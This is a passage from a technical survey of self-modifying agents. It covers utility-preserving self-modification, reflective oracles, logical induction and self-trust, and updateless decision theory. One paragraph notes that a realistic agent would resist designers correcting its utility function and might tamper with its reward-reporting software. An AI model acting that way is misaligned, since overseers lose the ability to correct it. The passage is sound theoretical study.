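The hedonistic agent makes the change, because it expects to score every later step as 1, and $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. The ignorant agent sees no difference, so it might make the change by accident. The realistic agent expects 0.6 from the next step and 0.1 from each step after that, which comes to only 1.5 after discounting, so it does not make the change.

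The theorems generalize this. For a hedonistic agent, switching to the constant utility function is optimal in every environment. An ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications, including disastrous ones. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs also acts optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. This is because the agent gives every observation a positive probability, so a successor that would act worse after even one observation has a strictly lower expected value than the present policy. An optimal agent therefore won't install it, and the same argument applies at each later step. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

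The paper concludes that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates its effects and judges the future by its present utility function. The "only if" is based on the failures of the hedonistic and ignorant agents, but agents could value actions in other ways. The paper calls the realistic agent's good performance nearly tautological, since the agent maximizes the same quantity that defines good performance.

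A realistic agent protects whatever utility function it starts with, so it will resist designers who try to correct a mistake in that function. It may also remove its own tendency to explore if exploring lowers its expected utility. The theorem doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the software that reports its rewards, and it gives no guarantee for an agent that optimizes imperfectly.

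Two other assumptions matter more for choosing a successor. First, the theorem assumes that the agent knows how each modification will change its later choices and can work out their value, so it never has to trust a successor it can't predict. Second, the theorem measures performance by the agent's own beliefs. If those beliefs exclude the true world, the theorem can hold and the agent can still install a terrible successor.

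### The grain-of-truth problem

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied a similar problem in 1993, for players in a game that repeats forever. Each player starts by assigning probabilities to the strategies the others might be using. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if the player assigns any positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

A Bayesian agent's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives the true world a positive probability $w$. Such an agent will almost surely come to predict the future as well as someone who knew the truth. Its total prediction loss relative to that person never exceeds $\log(1/w)$, so an agent with a prior of 1 in 1,024 loses at most 10 bits. This holds even if the world is unstable, for example because it contains other agents that are learning too.

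It is hard to find a set of hypotheses that includes agents who reason with that same set, and AIXI doesn't have one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that AIXI's hypotheses are environments whose probabilities a computer can approach from below, by running more programs for longer. AIXI's overall forecast, a weighted average of these environments, belongs to the same class. But AIXI also has to pick the best action, and its choices don't belong to the class. An environment that contains a second AIXI therefore matches none of the first one's hypotheses, even though both have unlimited computing power.

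Simply adding the missing agent to the list doesn't help. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a list of strategies that the other might use, and Ann's best strategy isn't on Bob's list. If Bob adds it, his beliefs change, so his own best strategy may change to one that isn't on Ann's list. If Ann adds that one, her best strategy may change again. They need lists that already contain the best responses to beliefs about the strategies on those lists.

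Small examples are easy to construct. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better in any single round by defecting. One example is the set of strategies that cooperate until some fixed round and defect from then on, or defect forever as soon as anyone defects. A player who expects the other to start defecting in round 20 may do best to start in round 19, which is another strategy in the set. But this set is tiny, and it works for a game whose rules both players know. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) aims for a class that contains every computable strategy and the best responses of the agents who reason about that class.

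### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer in general, such as whether a given program ever halts. An ordinary halting oracle can answer only about programs that don't use it. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle.

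Each question to the oracle is whether a program $T$ that can toss coins outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than a number $p$. The oracle says yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is less. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

This exception deals with programs designed to prove the oracle wrong. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let $r$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability $1 - r$. If $1 - r$ were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer yes, but then $r$ would be 1 and the program would never output 1. If $1 - r$ were less than 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no, but then $r$ would be 0 and the program would always output 1. So $r$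 must be 1/2, which means the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability.

Some programs run forever without giving any output. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, the oracle may treat its probability of outputting 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5. It has to use the same number each time.

The proof that reflective oracles exist uses a fixed-point theorem. Any table of oracle answers determines how the programs consulting it behave, and their behavior determines which tables would be correct. Because the oracle may answer at random in borderline cases, the sets of correct tables have the shape the theorem requires. The theorem therefore guarantees that some table is correct about the programs that use it.

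With such an oracle, an agent can find the probability of any program's output as precisely as it likes by repeatedly halving the range. It can also choose the best action. Suppose that action A is worth 0.7 and action B is worth 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.7 - 0.4 + 1) = 0.65$$

and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. The answer is yes, so it takes A. If the two actions were worth exactly the same, no finite amount of precision would reveal the tie, and an agent that kept calculating until it found a winner would never act. The oracle still gives an answer, perhaps at random, and either action is then fine. The best response to a world of oracle-using programs is therefore itself an oracle-using program, which is what the grain-of-truth problem requires.

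### What agents with a shared oracle can learn

Wyeth and colleagues prove two main results about agents that share a reflective oracle. The first concerns Bayesian players who know the rules of a computable game that repeats forever, but not one another's strategies. Their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing only their own strategy.

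The second result covers players who don't know the game and may not know that other players exist. These players use Thompson sampling. Each draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. Over time, the probability that a player's strategy is nearly the best response to the others approaches 1. The random draws matter because a purely Bayesian agent may think that exploring is too dangerous and so never find out that it is wrong.

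Earlier theorems had suggested that no large class could work. John Nachbar showed that, in many repeated games, a class of strategies can't satisfy four reasonable-looking conditions at once. One condition is that for every randomizing strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomizing strategy plays with at least some fixed probability. The oracle class violates this condition because it contains a strategy that, in round $t$, queries the oracle about what the $t$-th program on a list of all programs would do, and does the opposite. If the $t$-th program is deterministic, its action in round $t$ is therefore one that this strategy would never take.

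Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so both must randomize to avoid being exploited. A rational player randomizes only if heads and tails seem exactly equally good. After tiny random changes to the payoffs, exact ties almost never happen, and the players fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until the two options tie exactly. This answers the objection, but the result depends heavily on how the oracle handles borderline cases.

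### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI plans as if it will make the best choice at every later step, so it doesn't need to predict its own actions. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead learns about its own policy. It assigns probabilities to the policies it might be following, uses them to forecast its later actions, and takes the action that is best given that forecast. As it learns that it keeps choosing better actions than it forecast, it includes this improvement in its forecasts, so in effect it plans further and further ahead.

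Catt's team proved that Self-AIXI comes to match AIXI under certain conditions. One is that Self-AIXI's real policy is among those it considers, but the team didn't construct a class of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues constructed one by giving the agent a reflective oracle. They left open whether the agent meets another condition, which limits how much worse its forecasts of its own behavior can become after an unusual action.

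Meulemans and colleagues show that this condition can fail for agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and favor simple hypotheses, as Self-AIXI does. With a suitable choice of the programming language used to measure simplicity, there is a computable environment in which such an agent never learns to act optimally by its own beliefs, even though the true world is among its hypotheses. A grain of truth therefore guarantees good predictions about the path the agent takes, but not good decisions.

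Their own agents go further than Self-AIXI, which keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe" that produces both the agent's actions and its observations, so what the agent does can be evidence about the world. Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a similar program. It thinks that two universes are equally likely. In one, each player cooperates with probability 0.9. In the other, each cooperates with probability 0.1. If the agent supposes that it will cooperate, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first universe to 0.9, and the probability that the other player cooperates becomes

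$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

If it supposes that it will defect, this probability falls to 0.18. The agent may therefore cooperate where a standard game theorist would defect. Causal decision theorists object that the agent should ignore this kind of evidence because its choice doesn't affect the other player. Meulemans and colleagues answer that the agent is part of the world and doesn't intervene from outside it, so ignoring the evidence would make its predictions worse.

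They prove that agents of this kind belong to their own class of universes if they have a reflective oracle. They also introduce another oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about a single forecast that averages over all the programs that can consult the oracle. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't turn the probability that a program never stops into probability of some output. But every agent that uses it must have the same prior. Agents can also consult it only a limited number of times per action, so they can't plan perfectly over an infinite future.

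If agents use this inductor, plan further ahead over time and make ever smaller errors, they will settle into a pattern in which each agent acts nearly optimally given its beliefs, and those beliefs nearly match what it observes. This guarantee is weak because any set of deterministic policies can form such a pattern, given suitable beliefs. For example, an agent might never change its behavior because it is convinced that any change would be catastrophic, and so never test that belief.

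All these results are about agents whose programs stay fixed. An agent that plans as though it will freely choose every later action would make the ignorant agent's mistake if one of its actions rewired it. An agent that instead forecasts its later actions could avoid the mistake if its forecasts included the effects of the rewiring.

### Stronger successors and finite machines

A successor that runs on an ordinary computer, however fast, poses no special difficulty for the ideal agent, because every computable policy is already in the class. If the agent has the successor's source code, it can use the oracle to find the probability of each action before installing the program. But this approach avoids the problem behind the Vingean principle by giving the predecessor enormous computing power, which lets it predict the successor's particular actions.

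The problem returns if the successor is more powerful in the same sense. Meulemans and colleagues note that for any oracle, one can define another that answers questions about the machines using the first, including questions those machines can't settle. A successor could go through a list of all policies in its predecessor's class and, at step $t$, take whichever of two actions the $t$-th policy is less likely to take. If it has only its predecessor's oracle, its own policy is on the list, and when it reaches that policy it has to act at random, like the program that tried to prove the oracle wrong. With a stronger oracle, it could recognize exact ties and always break them the same way. Its policy would then differ from every policy on the list, so it would be outside the predecessor's class.

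Physical agents will have neither reflective oracles nor stronger ones. They have limited time and memory, and an agent's successor may have more of both. Some researchers conclude that an agent should do without a true hypothesis and use sets of probability distributions instead. The alternative is to approximate the ideal agent. Wyeth and colleagues show that some reflective oracles, and strategies that use them, are limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a sequence of guesses that approaches the right answer.

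However, the program may never be able to determine how close it is. For example, a program can guess whether another program will halt by running it and answering "no" until it halts and "yes" from then on. These guesses always end up correct, but a reader can't tell whether a "no" is final. A predecessor that has to choose a successor by a deadline would have to act on the guess it has then, and the theorems about the limit don't guarantee how good that guess will be.

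The proofs also assume that all the agents share one oracle, and different reflective oracles can give different answers in borderline cases. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for players in general, but sensible for an agent predicting itself. An agent could more easily share an oracle with its successor than with a stranger, because it could build its own approximation of the oracle into the successor. But if the successor used its extra computing power to improve the approximation, the two could disagree again.

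Meulemans and colleagues suggest a more practical approximation, which is to train a neural network on records of agents that predict one another. The network can then forecast the agents' behavior without simulating an endless chain of predictions about predictions. Large language models already predict text that includes both their own actions and their observations. It remains an open problem to train such networks so that their forecasts reliably approximate those of an ideal Bayesian in a changing world.

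## Agents that trust their own future probabilities

A predecessor that runs on an ordinary computer has no reflective oracle. It may be unable to prove much about a successor that thinks faster than it does, but it can still make estimates. If an agent assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own later probabilities, the Löbian obstacle becomes much weaker.

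### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

By Löb's theorem, a formal system that proves "if this system can prove φ, then φ is true" can also prove φ. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong replaced "this system can prove φ" with "this system assigns φ a high probability" and found that the theorem fails.

Say that a system believes a sentence if it assigns it a probability of at least 0.9. The system can prove that 0 ≠ 1, so it can also prove that it assigns 0 ≠ 1 a probability of at least 0.99. Suppose it can also prove that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Then it can prove that its probability for 0 = 1 is at most 0.01, and so that it doesn't believe 0 = 1. A conditional with a false "if" part is true, so the system can prove "if I believe that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Löb's theorem doesn't have to hold for this kind of belief, so the system can prove this conditional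 without also proving that 0 = 1.

A system that deals only in proofs can't make this argument, because it would have to prove its own consistency.

With probabilities, the usual proof of Löb's theorem breaks down at the step from "$L$ is provable" to "it is provable that $L$ is provable". An agent that gives $L$ a probability of 0.96 can be sure that this probability is at least 0.95, or any other number below 0.96, but it can't always be sure that it is at least 0.96. The argument therefore ends with "if $L$ has a probability of at least 0.96, then φ". But $L$ is the statement "if $L$ has a probability of at least 0.95, then φ", which is stronger, so the argument doesn't establish $L$.

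*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* concludes that there is no Löbian obstacle to probabilistic self-trust. The drawback is that some useful consequences of Löb's theorem also disappear, such as a method by which two programs can each prove that the other will cooperate.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a program that estimates quantities from informal arguments might escape the obstacle too. Suppose such a program receives an argument that another argument exists for some quantity being large. If the program trusts itself, it should raise its estimate immediately, without seeing the other argument. Weaver's machine couldn't rely on its assistant's proof in this way. But the idea remains speculative until someone understands better how such an estimator would work.

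### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

The failure of Löb's theorem removes an objection, but doesn't supply a system with sensible beliefs about itself. Alfred Tarski showed in 1936 that an expressive language can't contain a predicate that is true of exactly its own true sentences. If it did, it could also express "this sentence is false". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a way around this. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a language can contain a symbol for the probabilities of its own sentences.

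Let $P(\varphi)$ be the probability of φ. It would be natural to require that

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \iff P(\text{“}a < P(\varphi) < b\text{”}) = 1$$

for all fractions $a$ and $b$. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains why no assignment of probabilities can do this. Let $G$ be the sentence "the probability of $G$ is less than 1". If $P(G)$ is less than 1, the requirement makes the agent certain of that fact. But that fact is just what $G$ asserts, so $P(G)$ is 1. If $P(G)$ is 1, the agent is certain that $P(G)$ is less than 1, and by the requirement it must be right about this, so $P(G)$ is less than 1.

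Christiano and his co-authors kept only the left-to-right half of the requirement and proved that some assignment of probabilities satisfies that half. The agent can then describe its own probabilities as precisely as it likes, but not exactly. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". The sentence is true if you give it 29 percent and false if you give it 30. The agent gives it almost exactly 30 percent. It is certain that this probability lies between 29.99 and 30.001 percent, but thinks there is about a 30 percent chance that the probability is slightly below 30 percent. Reflective oracles, which grew out of this logic, handle borderline questions in a similar way.

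The agent gives $G$ a probability of 1, so it is certain that $P(G)$ is less than 1. It is also certain that the difference is smaller than a thousandth, a millionth, and so on. No ordinary number is greater than zero but smaller than every such fraction. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every probability assignment of this kind gives all of its probability to non-standard models of arithmetic, which contain extra "whole numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones.

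The agent also can't endorse the principle it obeys. The walkthrough notes that an agent certain of the principle in general would contradict itself. Researchers then hoped that an agent could start by giving the principle a small probability and gain more reflective power by repeatedly conditioning on it. But *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that an agent that obeys the principle must give zero probability to the combination of its own coherence and an internal version of the principle.

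Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* (2015) instead states such principles using a truth predicate. In this formulation, if it is true that the agent gives φ a probability of at least α, then the agent is certain that this is true.

Yudkowsky warned that Christiano's result didn't yet resolve the Löbian obstacle. The proof shows that a suitable assignment exists but not how to compute it, and nobody had worked through how a self-modifying agent would use it.

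### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) introduced a computable approach in *Logical Induction*. They asked what a reasoner could learn about mathematics over time, without requiring its beliefs to be right from the start. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents their theory as an answer to how an agent should assign probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor disproved.

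"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 0.7. On each day $n$, the reasoner publishes a price $P_n(\varphi)$ for every sentence φ and must buy and sell at that price. A slow deductive process also produces theorems. By day $n$, for example, it might have listed every theorem with a PA proof of at most $n$ characters.

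A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares in response to the prices. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Each way of making sentences true or false that the deductive process hasn't yet ruled out gives a possible value for the trader's holdings. The trader exploits the market if these possible values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

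Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can't prove this for all inputs at once. PA can prove it for any particular input by tracing the program's run, which takes longer as the inputs grow. Let $\varphi_n$ be the sentence "on input $n$, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2", and suppose that the reasoner always prices $\varphi_n$ at 60 cents on day $n$. A trader buys one share in $\varphi_1$ and waits until the deductive process has confirmed it. The share is now worth a dollar, so the trader has gained 40 cents. It then buys a share in that day's sentence and waits again. After 100 rounds it has made $40 and never had more than 60 cents at risk.

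The trader can continue forever, so these prices don't form a logical inductor. The same strategy works against any price that stays below $1 by a fixed margin on infinitely many days. A logical inductor's price for $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ must therefore approach $1, even if the deductive process won't finish checking $\varphi_n$ for another billion years. Garrabrant and colleagues call this provability induction.

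If the program were a successor and 0, 1 and 2 were its safe actions, the predecessor would become confident that the successor's next action will be safe without knowing which it will be, as the Vingean principle requires. This confidence would rest on a pattern that has held so far, not on a proof.

Logical inductors also work well on the examples that caused problems for earlier theories. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the probability an inductor gives to "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10% as $n$ grows. An inductor based on PA can't become certain that PA is consistent, because it never becomes certain of anything that PA can't prove. But if PA is consistent, the inductor becomes confident that no contradiction will turn up within any computable time limit, such as $2^n$ steps on day $n$.

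### How the algorithm sets its prices

Setting the prices is circular because traders react to them. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that could buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 or above would profit at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between.

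Their algorithm uses this fact to defeat one trader at a time. Each day it looks at the trader's strategy and searches for prices at which the trader can gain almost nothing, however the sentences turn out. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, so its total gain is always less than

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1$$

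The algorithm limits each efficient trader's losses with a budget and combines all of these traders into one. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. The algorithm sets prices that keep the combined trader from exploiting the market, so no efficient trader can exploit it.

In principle, a real computer could run the resulting program. But the program finds its prices by brute-force search, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

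### Trust in a later self

An inductor can assign probabilities to sentences about its own later probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, over time, its current probability for a sentence approaches the probability it expects to assign on any suitable later day. So in the limit, it doesn't expect its probability for a sentence to rise or fall.

An agent can expect its later probability for a sentence to equal its present one on average and still not trust its later self, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. Suppose an agent gives φ a probability of 0.5. It is certain that its later self will work out whether φ is true, and then assign φ a probability of 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. Its expected later probability is 0.5, the same as its present one, even though it is certain that its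 later self will be wrong about φ.

The self-trust theorem rules this out. Roughly, it states that

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

The inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on its later probability for φ being above $p$, is about $p$ or more. For example, it might now give a probability of 0.1 to a certain digit of π being a 7. Its current probability conditional on later giving this more than 0.95 is still about 0.95 or more.

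A trader could profit if this failed. Suppose that "the later price of φ will be above 90 cents" costs 20 cents, and "φ is true, and its later price will be above 90 cents" costs only 10 cents. The trader buys one share in the second sentence and sells 0.9 of a share in the first, which leaves it with 8 cents. If the later price is 90 cents or less, both sentences are false and the trader keeps the 8 cents. If the later price is above 90 cents, the trader owes 90 cents on the first sentence, which it can cover by selling a share in φ at that price. Its share in the second sentence now pays a dollar exactly when φ is true, which covers the share in φ it sold, so it still makes at least 8 cents. To stop traders from doing this again and again, the market must price the second sentence at 18 cents or more, which is 0.9 times the price of the first.

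There is an exception for sentences such as "the later price of this sentence will be below 50 cents". If the agent supposes that the later price will be exactly 50 cents, it should conclude that the sentence is false and value it at nothing. The trade above doesn't prevent this, because it requires the trader to sell at 50 cents and hold back at any lower price, however close. Continuous traders can't do that. The theorem therefore uses a blurred version of the condition:

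$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot \mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\big(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p_n\big)\big] \;\gtrsim_n\; p_n\cdot \mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\big(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p_n\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the inductor's expectation on day $n$, and $f(n)$ is the later day. The term $\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n)$ is 1 if $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 if it is false. $\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}$ is 0 if the later price is at or below $p_n$, and rises steadily to 1 as the price goes from $p_n$ to $p_n + \delta_n$. The sign $\gtrsim_n$ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The theorem holds for every sequence of sentences $\varphi_n$ that an efficient program can generate.

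The later day can be far away. If $f(n) = 2^n$, then on day 50 the inductor trusts the prices that it will publish on day 1,125,899,906,842,624, after seeing vastly more theorems and doing vastly more computing. It can't yet compute those prices, but it can accept in advance that they will be more accurate than its present ones. A consistent proof-based agent can't adopt the corresponding general principle about what it will later prove.

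### Trusting a different successor

The theorem concerns a single algorithm at two times. The trader in the example can complete its deal by selling φ at the later price because the same market sets both prices. A successor with its own program would have its own prices, and the predecessor wouldn't have to trade at them. The argument therefore gives a predecessor no reason to trust another inductor.

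A predecessor might still learn from a successor's track record. Garrabrant and colleagues compare provability induction to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to begin trusting the rest. But their theorem requires an efficient program that generates the claims, so it doesn't apply if producing each claim takes more computing power than the predecessor's traders have.

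An agent that averages its probabilities with those of a smarter successor can also become exploitable. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* describes two inductors based on PA, one of which also guards against traders with more computing time. The average of their prices need not be an inductor. Suppose the stronger inductor can work out whether each sentence in some sequence is true, and prices it near $1 if it is and near $0 if it isn't, while the weaker one can do no better than pricing each at 50 cents. The average price will then be about 75 cents for the true sentences and 25 cents for the false ones. An efficient trader can make about 25 cents each time by buying when the average is above 50 cents and selling when it is below, which it could not do against either inductor alone.

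The self-trust theorem covers one kind of stronger successor. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that if you keep an ordinary inductor's prices only for days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, the resulting sequence meets a stricter criterion, because even traders whose computing time grows exponentially can't exploit it. An ordinary inductor trusts its own prices on those days, so it trusts a stronger inductor, though one that is its own future self rather than a new design.

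No general theorem seems to establish when one logical inductor should trust another. *What comes with cheap math* describes a collaboration with Anson Berns to model this kind of trust.

### Deadlines and decisions

An agent usually has to choose a successor by a particular date, but the self-trust theorem guarantees nothing about any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if you change its prices on finitely many days. You could replace its prices for the first billion days with random numbers and every theorem about its long-run behavior would still hold, but an agent that consulted it on day 500 million would get nonsense. The 2017 paper acknowledges that the known bounds on how long an inductor takes to behave well are poor.

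Accurate beliefs also don't guarantee that a later self will act well. It might know exactly which bridge is unsafe and drive over it anyway, because its goals have changed or it chooses badly. The theory extends from sentences to quantities, so an inductor can trust its later estimate of what a bundle of goods is worth. But the theory has no rule for choosing between bundles or for deciding which questions should get more computing time.

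The obvious decision rule, taking the action with the highest expected payoff, can cause trouble. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives an example using Christiano's system. Let $G$ be the sentence "the probability of $G$ is less than 0.1", so the agent gives it a probability of 0.1. Action A pays 10 if $G$ is false and nothing if it is true. Action B always pays 5. A's expected payoff is 9, so the agent should take A.

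But suppose the agent is already certain it will take B. To evaluate A, it has to ask what would be true if it took A, and its probability for taking A is zero or immeasurably small. The rules for Christiano's system put almost no limits on what the agent may expect in that case. It may think $G$ would then probably be true, which makes A look worth less than 5. It therefore takes B, as it expected to, and never finds out that its opinion of A was wrong.

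Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear whether logical inductors reason well about suppositions that contradict known facts. An agent that is sure which successor it will install has to make such a supposition whenever it considers installing a different one.

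## Updateless agents that have no wish to change themselves

An agent with accurate beliefs and settled goals can still want to rewrite itself because it disagrees with how it will choose later. This is true of agents that follow causal decision theory (CDT), which recommends the action whose effects the agent expects to be best. The standard case against CDT is Newcomb's problem.

A predictor studies the agent's program and then prepares two boxes. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The agent can take the closed box alone or take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. The contents of the closed box are already fixed when the agent chooses, so taking both boxes always brings in $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. A CDT agent therefore takes both and gets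 $11,000 on average, while an agent that takes only the closed box gets an average of $990,000.

If a CDT agent hears about the game before the predictor has studied its program, it will want to rewrite that program to take one box. CDT favours actions with good effects, and the rewrite would cause the predictor to fill the closed box. CDT's own standards therefore lead the agent to abandon CDT. Demski and colleagues regard a decision theory that recommends switching to another one as in some sense inconsistent, and Demski writes in *Seeking Collaborators* that most existing decision theories have this problem.

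*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that designers can't rely on a CDT agent to find a better decision theory by itself, using a case called retro blackmail. A blackmailer already has the agent's original source code, and will make a threat only if the code shows that the agent would pay. The agent can still rewrite itself to refuse all such demands. But the blackmailer's prediction depends on how the old code behaves, and the CDT agent thinks its decision now has no influence on that. It therefore expects that committing to refuse would bring no benefit, and would leave it worse off if a threat came. So it doesn't rewrite itself, and the blackmailer, who foresees this, makes the threat.

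The agent would have done better to reason that the code the blackmailer is reading is the code now making this decision. If the agent decides to refuse, anyone who studies the code can see that it would, so there is no point in threatening it. CDT doesn't recommend reasoning this way, or switching to any theory that does. A CDT agent that rewrote itself would take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor studied it after the rewrite, but would still take both if the predictor had studied it before.

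Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action that would be the best news, so an EDT agent takes only the closed box. But it has trouble with threats and contracts. Suppose an agent sells parts on credit. If a buyer doesn't pay, the agent loses 50, and suing would cost it another 20 and recover nothing. Buyers read the agent's program before deciding whether to pay. If the program shows that the agent would sue, 5 percent of buyers default, and the agent loses an average of 0.05 × 70 = 3.5 per sale. If it shows that the agent wouldn't, 60 percent default, and the average loss is 0.6 × 50 = 30. But once a buyer has defaulted, suing means losing 70 instead of 50, so neither CDT nor EDT recommends it. Before any buyer reads its program, an agent of either kind would therefore gain by modifying itself so that it will sue.

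### Choosing as if in advance

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this reason for self-modification. When a buyer defaults, a UDT agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it knew how the buyer would behave, rather than the one that is best now that the buyer has defaulted. Judged from that earlier position, suing loses 3.5 and not suing loses 30, so the agent sues without needing to modify itself beforehand.

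Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time:

$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a \in A_o}\; \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the agent's actual policy, $A_o$ is the set of actions available after observation $o$, and "argmax" means the option that makes the quantity after it highest. The expectation uses the agent's prior $p$, its probabilities before it observed anything. An ordinary agent would first update $p$ on $o$, but a UDT agent uses $o$ only to find out which of its responses it is now choosing.

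The condition $\pi^*(o) = a$ is a sentence in the agent's own language that means "when I see $o$, I do $a$". An agent that hasn't worked out what it will do can consider this sentence for each action in turn without contradicting itself. The definition of $\pi^*$ also refers to $\pi^*$. This apparent circularity isn't a problem, because programmers know how to write programs that refer to their own source code.

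UDT has its own drawbacks. An agent that follows it makes some payments that can only lose money by the time they are due, as in a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. The agent also relies on its prior even if that prior is poor.

### One response or a whole policy

UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. You offer an agent a red button and a green button, and explain that it will choose twice. It will get $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. After its first press, you erase its memory of the press but not of your explanation, tell it that this is the second time, and ask it to choose again.

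The agent should press green twice. But suppose it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it presses red on the other occasion, whatever it does on this one. Pressing green is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, and pressing red is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, so UDT 1.0 picks red both times. It picks green only if it thinks the chance that it presses green on the other occasion is above one in three.

If you don't tell the agent which occasion it is, the difficulty disappears. The two occasions then look identical to the agent, so it responds the same way on both and compares $10 for green with $5 for red.

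Dai corrected the problem in 2010 with a version called UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy at once:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^* = \pi\big)$$

The button game has four policies. Green-green earns 10, red-red earns 5, and the two mixed policies earn nothing, so UDT 1.1 picks green-green.

The same game gives a UDT 1.0 agent a reason to rewrite itself. If it could press green the first time and modify itself to press green the second time, it would value that action at 10, compared with 4 for pressing red. So UDT 1.0 doesn't tile in every situation, and any theorem that it tiles must exclude games like this one.

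### Self-modification and fairness

UDT's advocates had long expected it to tile, but Demski and colleagues knew of no published proof before their own. To compare an agent that alters itself with one that doesn't, they assume that every self-modifying action $m$ has a counterpart $\hat m$ that looks the same to everyone else but changes nothing inside the agent. For example, a robot that can solder a new wire into its circuits can also pretend to solder one.

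They then define the effective policy. Take a policy, replace each self-modifying action with the corresponding pretence, and write the responses it would have forced directly into the policy. Repeat until no self-modification is left. For a robot that will reach a fork in a tunnel at noon, the result might be:

| What the robot observes | Policy | Effective policy |
|---|---|---|
| It is morning | Solder a wire that forces a left turn at the fork | Pretend to solder |
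| It is at the fork | Turn right | Turn left |

A robot with either policy pretends or appears to solder in the morning and turns left at noon.

This definition works only if the replacements end and their order doesn't matter. Suppose one action wires the robot to turn left and another, taken at a different moment, wires it to turn right. The formalism doesn't represent time, so the effective policy would depend on which replacement you made first. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases, along with endless loops of self-modifications that undo one another.

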